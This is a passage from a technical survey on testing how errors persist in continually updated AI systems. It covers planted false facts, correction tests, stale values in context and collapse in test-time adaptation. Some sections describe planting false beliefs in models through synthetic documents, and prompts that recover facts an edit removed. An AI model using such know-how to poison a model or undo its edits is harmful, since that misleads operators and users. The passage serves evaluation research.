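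The experiment compared two kinds of training material. One repeated the same sentence in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge. After the model was trained on the twentieth fact, its strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. To get a point on a persistence curve, one would still have to divide these accuracies by the model's accuracy on each fact just after training on it.

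They also tried distillation, which trains a model to imitate a "teacher", here a copy of the model that had the fact in its prompt. Accuracy on the earlier facts was 13% when the teacher wrote the training answers in advance, and 27 to 31% when the model being trained wrote them and the teacher supplied the probabilities for each next word.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on one fact, then on ten later facts, and varied the training material for the original and later facts independently. They repeated this for 24 original facts and three random seeds.

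| Original fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 points on average (95% interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing how the original fact was taught made no clear difference (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1). If errors behave like these facts, an error's lifetime depends more on what the system learns afterwards than on how it learned the error. In that case, a persistence curve from one stream of updates is little help in predicting persistence in another, even for the same model and error.

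It is less certain why varied examples preserve old facts better. Training on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. Varied examples may help partly because they change the model less. The researchers also tried forcing successive adapters to use more nearly orthogonal inputs, which by analogy with the delta rule should reduce interference. This lowered the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, but accuracy on questions that required using the facts was 46.7% with the constraint and 44.4% without it. The overlap was already tiny without the constraint, so this was a weak test of whether lowering it reduces interference.

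Facts that had disappeared from the model's answers still affected its probabilities. The researchers tracked the log-probability of a standard sentence stating each fact, a measure of how likely the model is to produce it. In 54 combinations of fact and seed with repeated statements, the model failed every question about the fact after the twentieth write. In the median case, 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. Because the scale is logarithmic, losing the other 31% can mean a large drop in probability. If learning a fact had raised the log-probability by 10 (in natural logarithms), the sentence would still be about 1,000 times likelier than before training, but about 22 times less likely than just after it.

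So a planted fact can fade from a model's answers without being contradicted and still affect the model's internal probabilities. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers. They compared each model with the original model, not with a clean fork that had learned every fact except the one in question. Learning the nineteen other short sentences might raise the probability of any sentence in the same formats, including one the model had never seen. Comparing each model with a clean fork would show how much of the 69% is due to the fact itself.

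The study also measured retention, not harm. It counted 1% as a failure because the model was meant to keep the facts, whereas an operator would be glad to see a false billing currency vanish that fast. But the model didn't go back to its original answers. Among the wrong answers about the 54 lost facts, 68.8% contained material from a fact written later. In a forked test, both copies would probably give the same wrong answer from the later fact, so the effect of the first error would be close to zero while users still got wrong answers. Even with varied examples, average accuracy on a small set of unrelated maths, knowledge and formatting tasks had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty writes.

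### Errors in connected facts

Training a model on a false fact about one thing can also disturb its knowledge of others. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Two facts are linked if they share an entity, such as a person, company or country. The researchers trained a model on a false version of one fact, for example that the capital of France is Lyon, then tested it on true facts one to five links away.

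Their measure is the flip rate. At each distance $d$, they took up to 30 facts and kept the $C_d$ facts that the model had answered correctly before the update. If $F_d$ of these became wrong, the flip rate is $F_d / C_d$. They used exactly the same wording before and after. In one set of runs on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, the rates were:

| Links from the false fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
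|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 93.9% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 74.6% |

These rates are very high, and they hardly fall after the second link. If errors were spreading from link to link, we would expect a steeper decline. General damage from the training would produce a flat pattern like this one. Each update used 150 questions and answers that taught the false fact and 500 others meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. A copy trained only on those 500 would have been the natural control, but the researchers compared the updated model with the original. They also set aside 50 unrelated questions to detect general damage, but the paper reports no scores for them.

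Another of their experiments makes general damage look likely. They gave models 100 false facts at once, all from one of two public test sets, then asked about facts that shared no entity with any of them. Qwen3.5-9B got about 90% of its previously correct answers wrong with either set. Gemma-4-31B, a larger model from Google, got 76.5% wrong with one set and 9.3% with the other. One hundred updates are a harsher treatment than one, but the result shows that answers can flip without being closely connected to the false facts.

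Zhang and colleagues' main claim is about a fact's popularity, which they define as the number of facts in the network with the same answer. In all four models they tested, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones. They also argue that a false update to a popular fact does more damage elsewhere, but the evidence for this is mixed. Their figures support it most clearly for Qwen3.5-9B, yet in a separate breakdown for that model, with ten false facts in each group, the average flip rate was 80.5% after updates to popular facts and 85.1% after updates to rare ones. The safer lesson for testers is to include well-known facts among the probes, because they seem to flip easily.

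The effect of model size is also unclear. The paper describes larger models as showing more persistent damage at a distance, but its pooled flip rates don't rise steadily with size. They were 37.7% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, 52.4% for the 9-billion one, 33.6% for the 27-billion one and 21.3% for Gemma-4-31B, the largest. The 9-billion model's rate is also far below its rates in the table above, so the flip rate seems to depend heavily on which false facts are chosen.

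The researchers tested each model right after the update and did not train it on any later data, so their results correspond to only the first point of a persistence curve for the connected-facts probes. We can't tell from them whether the flipped facts would have recovered after another hundred updates.

### Comparing a system with its updates switched off

A tester who can't plant an error can still examine what a system's updates do by running the system with and without them. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the FACTPROP researchers) makes this comparison for world models, which predict how a robot will respond to its actions. In the paper's simulations, the robot changes suddenly, for example when an arm picks up a load or a leg joint fails. The model adapts as it reads 64 time steps of observations, then predicts the next 40 steps (two seconds) without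 new observations.

The researchers ran each prediction with the model's updates on and again with them off. If $E_h$ is the prediction error at step $h$, the share of the error that the updates remove is

$$s_h = 1 - \frac{E_h^{\text{on}}}{E_h^{\text{off}}}$$

On each simulated robot task, the paper compares its own model, ε-WM, with the stronger of two older designs, ReBAL and MOLe. The table gives the results 20 to 30 steps after the change.

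| Model | Error removed at step 1 | Error removed at step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-WM (average of five tasks) | 50% | 33% |
| ReBAL (range over three tasks) | 38–69% | 1–9% |
| MOLe (range over two tasks) | 32–34% | 27–33% |

ReBAL stores its adaptation in an internal state that it keeps overwriting with its own predictions, so the benefit is nearly gone after two seconds. MOLe stores it in parameters that stay fixed during the prediction. ε-WM has a fast memory that shrinks by a fifth at every step and two other memories that stay fixed. Making those two shrink at the same rate as the fast one cut the share removed at step 40 from 33% to 4%. This identifies which part of the system makes an adaptation last, and a tester could use the same method to find which part preserves an error.

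The adaptations here were useful, so it was good that they persisted. For a wrong adaptation, $s_h$ would be negative, because the system would predict better with its updates off. One estimate was negative. In the first four steps after a change on a simulated hopping robot, MOLe's updates increased the error at step 1 by an estimated 7%, with an interval from a 29% increase to a 14% decrease, so they may have helped slightly or done harm. The study also included brief knocks, which a model could mistake for lasting changes. ε-WM's slow memory moved no further after a knock than before it, but 1.4 to 1.9 times as far after a lasting change.

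Switching off updates takes fewer resources than planting errors, but it tests all the updates together, so ten good ones can hide a bad one. The world-model study also measured how long an adaptation lasts when no new observations arrive, which is different from how long it survives later updates.

The same approach can show where an error is stored. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) describes a test for models that look up facts in an external database. The experimenters delete a fact from the database, then ask about it with the database switched off and on. A correct answer with the database off suggests that the fact is still in the model's parameters. If the model is correct only with the database on, it must be using the remaining records. For example, if invoices still come out in dollars after someone deletes the note "bills in dollars", but come out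 in euros when the whole memory is off, another note or an old invoice is probably responsible.

### What planted errors can't show

A planted error may differ from the errors a system picks up by itself. Researchers tend to choose false claims that are easy to recognise, such as that a metal melts in the cold, and teach them with dozens of training steps. The invoice assistant's error, by contrast, was plausible and came from a single email.

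Sun and colleagues found that a planted text spread very little into other answers unless its key word had a probability below about one in a thousand before training. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* reports that facts that conflicted with the model's knowledge also lasted longer than mundane versions or randomised text. Experiments with outlandish facts may therefore exaggerate how far and how long an ordinary mistake would spread. A tester can reduce this problem by planting errors that range from ordinary to absurd, or by replaying mistakes the system has made.

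Even then, the later stream may not match what follows a natural error. The tester plants an error once, whereas a natural error often has a cause that keeps operating. If the assistant mistook the currency in one supplier's quotation for the client's, it may do the same with the next quotation. Each repetition would renew the error, so a test with a single planted email would make the error look shorter-lived than it is. The test could also make the error look longer-lived, because a client who sees a dollar invoice may complain, and an artificial stream of other firms' invoices contains no such complaint.

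Planting also can't show how often errors occur, because the tester decides how many there are. If 30 of 100 planted errors are still measurable after a thousand updates, the 30% measures how many errors last that long once they have occurred, whether the system makes one a day or one a year. Measuring how often they occur requires sampling the system's real updates and checking them. Nor can planting show how large a real error's initial effect would be, because a planted error's initial effect depends on how hard the tester trained the false item into the model.

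## Testing whether later contradiction removes the error

The persistence curves so far came from streams that contained nothing about the planted error. In use, someone may eventually tell the system the truth. The correction test measures how much of the error remains as residue after that.

### The correction test

This test needs four copies of the saved state. The tester plants the error in two of them and a harmless item in the other two. One copy of each kind then receives the truth while its partner receives a neutral message, and all four process the same later stream. For the invoice assistant, the number of drafts in dollars out of 100 might then be:

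| | Neutral message | Client writes "We pay in euros" |
|---|---|---|
| Error planted | 70 | 5 |
| No error planted | 2 | 1 |

The error's effect was 0.88 at the start. Between the two corrected copies it is now 0.04, so the residue is about 5% of the original. Between the two uncorrected copies it is 0.68, or 77% of the original, so 23% of the error faded without correction. Without the uncorrected pair, a tester would attribute that fading to the client's message too. Measuring a residue this small takes several hundred drafts from each copy.

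The tester then repeats the test with larger doses of correction: the truth stated once, the same sentence ten times, and ten messages in varied wording that also mention consequences, such as the bank account for euro payments. Each dose starts from the same saved state so that their effects don't accumulate. The wording may matter a good deal, because repeating one sentence might fix the assistant's answer about the currency but not its invoices, as with the facts that O'Neill and colleagues taught that way.

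Research on planting false facts may also apply to corrections, since the model has to learn both. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true. Consistency between the documents and direct reinforcement of the claim mattered more than realism, and the apparent credibility of the source made little difference. If corrections work the same way, an official letter from the client would work little better than a plain note with the same content.

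### What a correct answer leaves open

Suppose the corrected assistant now answers "euros". The correction may have removed the error, or it may only be outweighing it for the moment.

A small calculation shows how the old answer could return. The log-odds of a dollar draft are the natural logarithm of the probability of dollars divided by the probability of euros. The clean assistant drafts 2% of invoices in dollars, so its log-odds are −3.9. The error added 6.1, which raised them to 2.2, or 90% dollars. If the correction subtracts 8, the log-odds fall to −5.8 and only 0.3% of drafts use dollars. But if the correction's effect halves every 100 updates and the error's effect halves every 400, 17% of drafts use dollars after 200 updates and 21% after 400, although nobody has repeated the mistake.

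Under the plain delta rule, the error can't return this way if it shares a key with the correction. It could return in a layer that only adds new entries, and presumably in slow weights too. The tester therefore has to keep checking for the error long after the correction appears to have worked.

An assistant that always picks the likelier currency answers "euros" at both −0.1 and −5.8, so its answer alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Where the model's probabilities are available, the tester should compare them between the corrected copies.

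After a correction, the tester should also count true answers, the planted error and other wrong answers separately, because an accuracy score can't distinguish a surviving error from general confusion. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) used the same three categories after training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on false versions of facts. For facts the model hadn't known before, it gave the false answer 55.6% of the time, another wrong answer 37.2% and, oddly, the true answer 7.1%.

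Paraphrased questions reveal some outdated answers that direct questions miss. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) replaced single facts in Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and then asked about them in other words. After ordinary adapter training, the model still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of questions on one test set and 3.6% on another. The paper's own method, which tries to suppress the old answer, reduced these rates to 1.3% and 0.03%. After a long series of updates, ordinary adapter training left the old answer active in 17.1% of cases for the Qwen model and 11.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The higher rates might mean that old answers had returned, but they come from a different test, and the study had no comparison model that had never been trained on the old facts.

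The tester can also have the model compare the two versions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) scored belief in a false fact by averaging three measures: a multiple-choice question, graded free answers, and a task in which the model read a true and a false account and reasoned about which was likelier. Alternatively, the tester can push back after the correction by writing, "I thought this client paid in dollars?" If the copy that once held the error gives in more often than the clean copy, some of the error remains.

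Push-back in conversation is a poor way to correct an error in the weights. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that false beliefs trained in through 10,000 synthetic documents per fact withstood push-back better than false beliefs that depended on a prompt. Even if a user talks such a model out of an error in one conversation, the error may reappear in the next unless the system learns from the exchange.

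### Recovering an overwritten answer

If ordinary questions don't reveal the error, the tester can search for an input that brings it back. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* for model editing, which replaces one fact by changing selected weights. They used five editing techniques on three models, the newest being Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One edit, for example, changed an athlete's position from quarterback to midfielder. The edits looked successful, changing 85% to 97% of the answers.

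The researchers then trained a prefix, a series of 16 vectors placed before the question, to restore the model's original answers about 1,000 overwritten facts. On 1,000 other overwritten facts, the same prefix restored the original model's top answer 80% of the time. A prefix made of ordinary text, which anyone could type into a chat window, restored it 49% of the time.

The matrix memory described earlier suggests one reason facts can come back after an edit. A weight edit has its full effect only when the input produces a key similar to the one the edit was written for, so a prefix that changes the key can weaken the edit. For one technique, Baser and colleagues found that the prefix cut the edit's contribution by 64 to 87%. The cut was about as large for facts that did not come back, so it can't fully explain why others did.

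I expect a lower recovery rate for errors like the invoice assistant's, because the currency error came from one email, whereas the overwritten facts were true and the models had learned them in their original training, probably from many documents. The prefix also works partly by improving recall in general, since it raised the average share of correct answers in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%. A tester should therefore try the same prefix on the copy that never held the error. If both copies then output "dollars", the prefix created the answer and revealed no residue.

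Other researchers change the weights to undo an edit. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reversed chosen edits while largely preserving the others. Its method relies on the hypothesis that edits occupy separable components of the changed matrix as long as there aren't too many edits. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) addresses the harder problem of identifying and undoing an edit without knowing what it was or having the original weights. Both papers study deliberate, compact edits. An error the assistant picked up during months of ordinary fine-tuning may be harder to isolate, and an operator who kept the earlier weights might prefer to restore them.

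### Damage to unrelated knowledge

A correction can remove the error and still leave the model worse off. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, taught language models 2,000 facts and then another 1,000. They went on to train them on statements contradicting the second group, and checked how many of the 2,000 unrelated facts survived. The models were GPT-2 in two sizes and GPT-J-6B. For the smallest, ordinary fine-tuning gave these accuracies:

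| Contradictory facts | Unrelated facts | The new statements | Paraphrases of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 57.6% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 99.8% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 99.1% | 44.2% |

The model lost roughly 80% of the unrelated facts after 1,000 contradictions, but about 7% after 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing. It scored nearly perfectly on the new statements in the trained wording, but about 50% in other wordings.

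Surprisingly, ten contradictions did more damage than a thousand. The training procedure may explain part of this, because forcing a model to learn ten sentences perfectly can move its weights a long way. Fine-tuning also took twice as many passes through the data for contradictory facts as for compatible ones. But when Clemente and colleagues trained adapters with identical settings for both kinds of fact, the contradictory ones still did far more damage. Contradiction itself therefore seems to matter, although the 80% figure depends on the training method. When the researchers changed only the 8,000 neurons most relevant to ten new facts, the model kept 60% of the unrelated facts and learned 99% of the new statements.

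The larger models showed the same pattern, but all three models date from 2019 to 2021. It is unclear whether newer models would be damaged as badly in this comparison. The nearest evidence is the FACTPROP experiment with 100 false facts, in which two much newer models usually lost most of their correct answers about unrelated entities. That experiment had no group of compatible facts, so it can't show how much of the damage came from contradiction.

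Counting wrong answers can also understate the damage. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) measured the loss instead, which rises as a model gives the right answer less probability. It took 300 questions about real historical events, kept the half the base model already answered confidently, and compared the loss on them before and after training on new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the loss on 94.7% of these known facts, and the paper's own method raised it on 68.9%.

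However, a model may still store facts that it seems to have lost. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model answered 87% of 422 old facts correctly before fine-tuning, but its accuracy on them collapsed as it learned new facts. Removing one dominant direction kept accuracy on the old facts close to its original level, while removing a random direction had no effect. Removing the dominant direction also lowered accuracy on the new facts, so using this method to recover unrelated knowledge after a correction might also weaken the correction.

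Clemente and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions before training on them. Their simple classifiers used a model's internal signals to label statements as new, familiar or contradictory, with about 95% accuracy for the original GPT-2. Such a filter could mark updates that need extra checks. It shouldn't simply reject them, because every correction of a learned error also contradicts what the model has learned.

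### How eight methods handled outdated facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B when facts change. The researchers extracted changed and unchanged facts from four copies of Wikipedia, dated November 2025 to February 2026. Six methods trained on 500 changed facts at each stage, while the other two, which compress text, used the relevant articles. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how well answers match the reference.

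With self-distillation, in which the teacher is the model's own previous version, the model learned the changes poorly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The teacher still gave the outdated answers, so imitating it pulled the model back towards them. Self-distillation would presumably also protect an error from correction if the teacher already had it.

Online reinforcement learning did best among the methods that change weights. The version tested, GRPO, has the model sample a group of answers to each question, marks each one right or wrong, and makes the better ones more likely. It scored 1.6 points above the untrained model on average, and its largest gain was 6.2 points, at the second stage. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged, reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell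 from 0.32 to 0.26. None of the eight methods replaced outdated facts reliably.

Group sampling is less effective when the model gives the wrong answer almost every time. If every sampled answer is "dollars", all of them get the same score, and comparing them does not move the model towards "euros". A correction test for such a system should therefore include errors planted strongly enough that the correct answer almost never appears in the samples.

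GRPO also did badly when its rewards were noisy. In another task, the models read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days, which the text gives little basis for predicting. GRPO's accuracy dropped on both past and future years, whereas self-distillation's rose to about 62% on future years. Customer feedback can also be noisy, so a system that learns easily from corrections may learn just as easily from mistaken complaints. The study used a single model with its reasoning mode off. It also supplied true updates to outdated facts, which is a little different from correcting claims that were false from the start.

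### Corrections in the text a model reads

Many assistants receive corrections only as text. Their weights stay fixed, and both the wrong statement and the correction remain in the conversation. This differs from an error in the weights, but it also happens when an agent adds a correction to its notes without deleting the faulty note.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) gave nine models short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured how likely they were to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on" with each day. The control text placed a dinner on Thursday, so the word appeared equally often but never applied to the meeting. In eight of the nine models, the odds of the overridden day against the corrected one were about 1.8 to 10 times higher than in the control, a difference of 0.6 to 2.3 nats (units of natural logarithm).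 A model may still answer correctly, because even a tenfold increase only raises odds of 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 100.

Ding also blocked parts of each model from attending to the overridden sentence. This showed that the final answer drew directly on that sentence in three models, but in six the old value reached the answer through later text, including the correction itself. He concludes that adding a correction is less effective than removing the wrong text.

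An outdated value can influence a model for several turns after the user changes it. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models in dialogues where a user changed a request, such as a booking detail. Four turns after the change, hiding the original mention of the old value still lowered that value's log-probability, relative to the new one, by 4.7 to 11.6. These figures are large partly because a model can hardly suggest a value once its only mention is hidden. A fairer comparison used matched dialogues in which the same mention was either still valid or out of date. Hiding the mention shifted the log-probability by 14.7 on average when it was valid and by 6.3 when it was out of date, so the update had weakened the old mention's influence but not ended it.

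Repeated changes cause mistakes. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) reassigned a variable many times and asked for its current value. Of 333 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. Texts of the same length without reassignments caused almost no errors. When the model answered with an old value, a simple classifier applied to its internal state still gave the current value an average probability of 85%, so the internal state still contained the information needed to answer correctly.

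Newer models do much better on the simple version. After 256 changes, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 tests, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. In warehouse and software logs with 2,048 dependent operations, however, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both got all 40 right when given a summary of the final state. Answering from the logs requires long chains of bookkeeping as well as ignoring old values, so the failures don't measure residue alone.

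The results by Guo and colleagues also matter for the design of a correction test:

- Multiple choice can hide the error. On one test Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate in both formats, but 82.1% of its wrong free answers were old values, compared with 29.4% of its wrong multiple-choice answers.
- A correction that names the error may revive it. When a reminder that a value was out of date moved closer to the question, Qwen's rate of old-value answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave none in either position. It is worth comparing "We pay in euros, not dollars" with "We pay in euros".
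- An immediate check is too generous. In a small model, Pythia-160M, the researchers repaired the internal record of an update, which fixed 92.8% of failures if the question came straight afterwards. It fixed 8.7% of the same failures if the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first.

### When nobody contradicts the error

These experiments all included a contradiction, but a live system may run for years before it receives one. Suppose a wrong figure appears in every quarterly report, and each report has one reader. If one reader in ten would check the figure, and half of those who spot the mistake would report it, the average wait for a correction is $1/(0.1 \times 0.5) = 20$ quarters, or five years. The wait is longer if the topic is rare, because the error seldom appears, or if a user fixes each invoice by hand without reporting the error.

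An error can also keep a system from seeing the evidence that could correct it. Suppose an assistant that arranges payments has wrongly learned that a certain bank rejects euro transfers, so it sends them all through a different bank. It never finds out that the first bank would accept them, because it never tries. If it tried that bank once in every 200 transfers, it would take 200 transfers on average to see one succeed there, and one success might not be enough to change its behaviour.

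To detect this, the tester can run the forked copies twice, once letting them choose their own actions and once forcing some transfers through the avoided bank. If the error disappears only in the forced run, the system can learn from the evidence but doesn't encounter it on its own. If the error survives both runs, more exposure won't be enough. When the results are close, counting the contradictions in each run shows which explanation is more likely.

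Facts in slow weights can drop out of a model's answers without being contradicted, and a contradiction that fixes one answer can leave the error active in other wordings or in the model's probabilities. The rule that errors last until something contradicts them is therefore unreliable in general, though it is nearly right for a delta-rule memory without decay if later entries use orthogonal keys and the correction arrives at the error's own key. Testers can instead measure how many corrections of a given kind reduce the remaining error below a chosen limit, and how often the live system receives such corrections. If it takes ten varied corrections and the system receives one a month, the error may last most of a year after the first correction.

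## Running long streams to see whether errors accumulate

A live system also makes mistakes that nobody planted, and it may learn from them. A tester can check whether these mistakes build up by letting the system adapt over a long stream of inputs and comparing its error rate with that of a copy that never adapts. Most of the evidence comes from test-time adaptation of image classifiers, where experimenters use labels only for scoring.

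### How a mistake becomes the next target

One common method is entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. For each batch of images, the system makes its predictions, averages their entropy, changes its weights slightly to lower that average, and keeps the changed weights for the next batch.

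Suppose a model gives a foggy photo of a frog 60% for "cat" and 40% for "frog". Lowering the entropy makes "cat" even more likely, because the update raises the higher probability without using the true class. The same weights process every photo, so the next foggy frog may start at 62% for "cat".

Training on pseudo-labels, which are the system's own top guesses, works similarly to entropy minimisation but pushes hardest on different predictions. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the favoured class and $z$ its log-odds. A step of entropy minimisation raises $z$ in proportion to $z\,p(1-p)$, and a pseudo-label raises it in proportion to $1-p$. At 60% confidence, these are about 0.10 and 0.40. At 90%, they are about 0.20 and 0.10. Pseudo-labels therefore reinforce the least confident guesses most, which is why many methods skip predictions the model is unsure of, though this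 filter still lets confident mistakes through.

Tent, from 2021, is the best-known early method based on entropy. Many image networks rescale the signals in each layer to a standard mean and spread, then apply a learned scale and shift. Tent recomputes the mean and spread from each incoming batch and trains only the scales and shifts.

CoTTA followed in 2022 for conditions that keep changing. It has two copies of the model, a teacher that supplies the targets and a student that trains on them. After each step, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

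$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, one bad update barely changes the teacher's next targets. But the original weights' share of the teacher's moving average halves every 693 updates, so mistakes that keep entering the student eventually reach the teacher. CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over altered versions of each image and resets a few random weights to their original values at every step.

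### Designing the stream

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10-C, a set of 10,000 small photos in ten classes, each damaged in 15 ways such as fog, blur and noise. One pass through all 15 at the highest severity uses 150,000 images, which gives about 2,300 updates with batches of 64. ImageNet-C applies the same kinds of damage to photos in about 1,000 classes. In a third benchmark, CCC, one kind of damage fades out as another fades in.

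The tester has to decide how long the stream runs, whether conditions repeat, and in what order the classes appear. Repeating conditions is realistic, since a street camera records the same lighting every day. It also makes the comparison fair, because if the seventh round of fog uses the same photos as the first, a higher error rate can't be due to harder photos. Class order matters because a real camera may record twenty cars in a row, and a batch that is almost all cars skews the model's update.

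The never-adapted copy shows whether adaptation helps. A second baseline, which only recomputes the mean and spread for each batch, can't accumulate errors because it carries nothing from one batch to the next. If Tent's accuracy falls below this baseline's, the cause is probably what Tent learned from its own outputs. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) found that recomputing alone raised accuracy on the most severe damage from 56.5% to 79.6%, and Tent's training added only another 1.9 points.

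### Twenty visits to the same conditions

Hoang, Vo and Do (*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, 2024) repeated the standard sequence of conditions 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together. They tested their own method, PeTTA, and several others, including the teacher-student methods RoTTA and TRIBE. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Visit | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 20 | Never adapted |
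|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 24.6 | 29.6 | 42.8 | 46.2 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 43.5 |
| PeTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 24.3 | 22.6 | 22.5 | 22.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
| RoTTA, ImageNet-C | 68.3 | 61.8 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 96.6 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| TRIBE, ImageNet-C | 63.6 | 64.9 | 71.7 | 73.5 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 82.0 |

After one visit to CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA looks as good as PeTTA and far better than no adaptation, but by the seventh it is worse than no adaptation. On ImageNet-C, RoTTA improves for three visits before it fails. A ten-visit test on ImageNet-C would miss the failure of TRIBE, whose error rises from 79.8% to 96.5% over the next two visits.

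RoTTA's failure was an adaptation collapse. On the last visit to CIFAR-10-C, it labelled 44% of birds, 44% of dogs and 51% of frogs as deer, and 46% of ships as airplanes.

Hoang and colleagues explain how errors can accumulate, using a classifier that sorts single numbers into two equally common classes. Class A values scatter around 0 and class B values around 2. The classifier stores an estimated centre and spread for each class and uses them to label new values. It then moves each class's centre 5% of the way towards the values it has just assigned to that class. To imitate a difficult stream, they relabelled 10% of the correctly recognised B values as A at every step.

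Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of values labelled A that really belong to B. The average value labelled A is then $2\varepsilon$ instead of 0, and A's centre drifts towards it. If $\varepsilon$ stayed at 10%, the centre would settle at 0.2. But a centre that has moved towards B captures more B values, so $\varepsilon$ rises and the centre moves again. In general, if the true centres are $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and A's estimated centre is a distance $d$ from $\mu_1$, the drift continues while

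$$\varepsilon > 1 - \frac{d}{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}$$

The drift ends when the classifier labels everything A. At that point $\varepsilon$ is 50% and A's centre is at 1, the average of all the data. In the simulation, the two clusters merged within 6,000 values, while a run without the relabelling stayed accurate. For a given $\varepsilon$, moving the centre by 1% at a time instead of 5% would slow the drift but not change where the centre ends up.

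The researchers add the mistakes to this model themselves, and the mistakes go in only one direction, so the model can't predict when a real network will collapse. But it suggests that similar classes should merge first, as they did in RoTTA.

PeTTA measures how far each class's internal features have moved from their original average. As the distance grows, it pulls the weights back more strongly and slows the teacher's updates. With a pull of fixed strength instead, the average error on CIFAR-10-C was at least 42%, compared with 22.8% for the full method. PeTTA needs some data from the original training conditions, and its results have varied across replications. Hoang and colleagues report an average error of 64% on a CCC stream of 80,000 updates, compared with 83% without adaptation. In a later study by another group, it was slightly less accurate on CCC than the unadapted model.

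### Fixing the teacher

That later study, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026), kept the teacher at its original weights, equivalent to setting $\beta$ to 1, and let only the student learn. Its first experiment used two simple training objectives. "Consistency" trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on altered images, and "contrastive" brings together the features of two versions of the same image. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the unadapted model scores 18.0%.

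| Objective | Teacher | One pass | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Moving average | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Consistency | Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Contrastive | Moving average | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% |

A single pass shows almost no difference between the two kinds of teacher. Sójka and colleagues then tried a fixed teacher in four published methods on five long streams, with two batch sizes. The original versions scored at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of the 40 combinations, compared with 3 for the versions with a fixed teacher.

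A fixed teacher makes the same mistakes each time the stream returns to the same data, but they don't compound, because the student's errors never reach the teacher. Fixing the teacher also slows learning. CoTTA's accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream fell from 52.8% to 35.4% when its teacher was fixed.

It is unclear how long CoTTA could have kept that lead. With $\beta$ set to 0.9999, it did better than a fixed teacher over 20 passes but much worse by 100. A teacher that updates more slowly can therefore do well on a 20-pass test just by delaying the failure.

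Researchers have tested text models much less. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of changing domains for question answering, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis, because none existed. For example, a model might move from film reviews to restaurant reviews without seeing any labels. In the paper's own method, the teacher predicts several times with different parts of the network switched off. If the teacher is unsure but its predictions broadly agree, the method adjusts its answer. If they disagree too much, the student skips the example. The paper reports that all the existing methods lost performance as domains changed, while its own remained more stable. An independent test would be useful, since the benchmark and the winning method come from the same paper. The tasks are also narrower than the work of a general assistant.

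### A stream of 256 batches without a collapse

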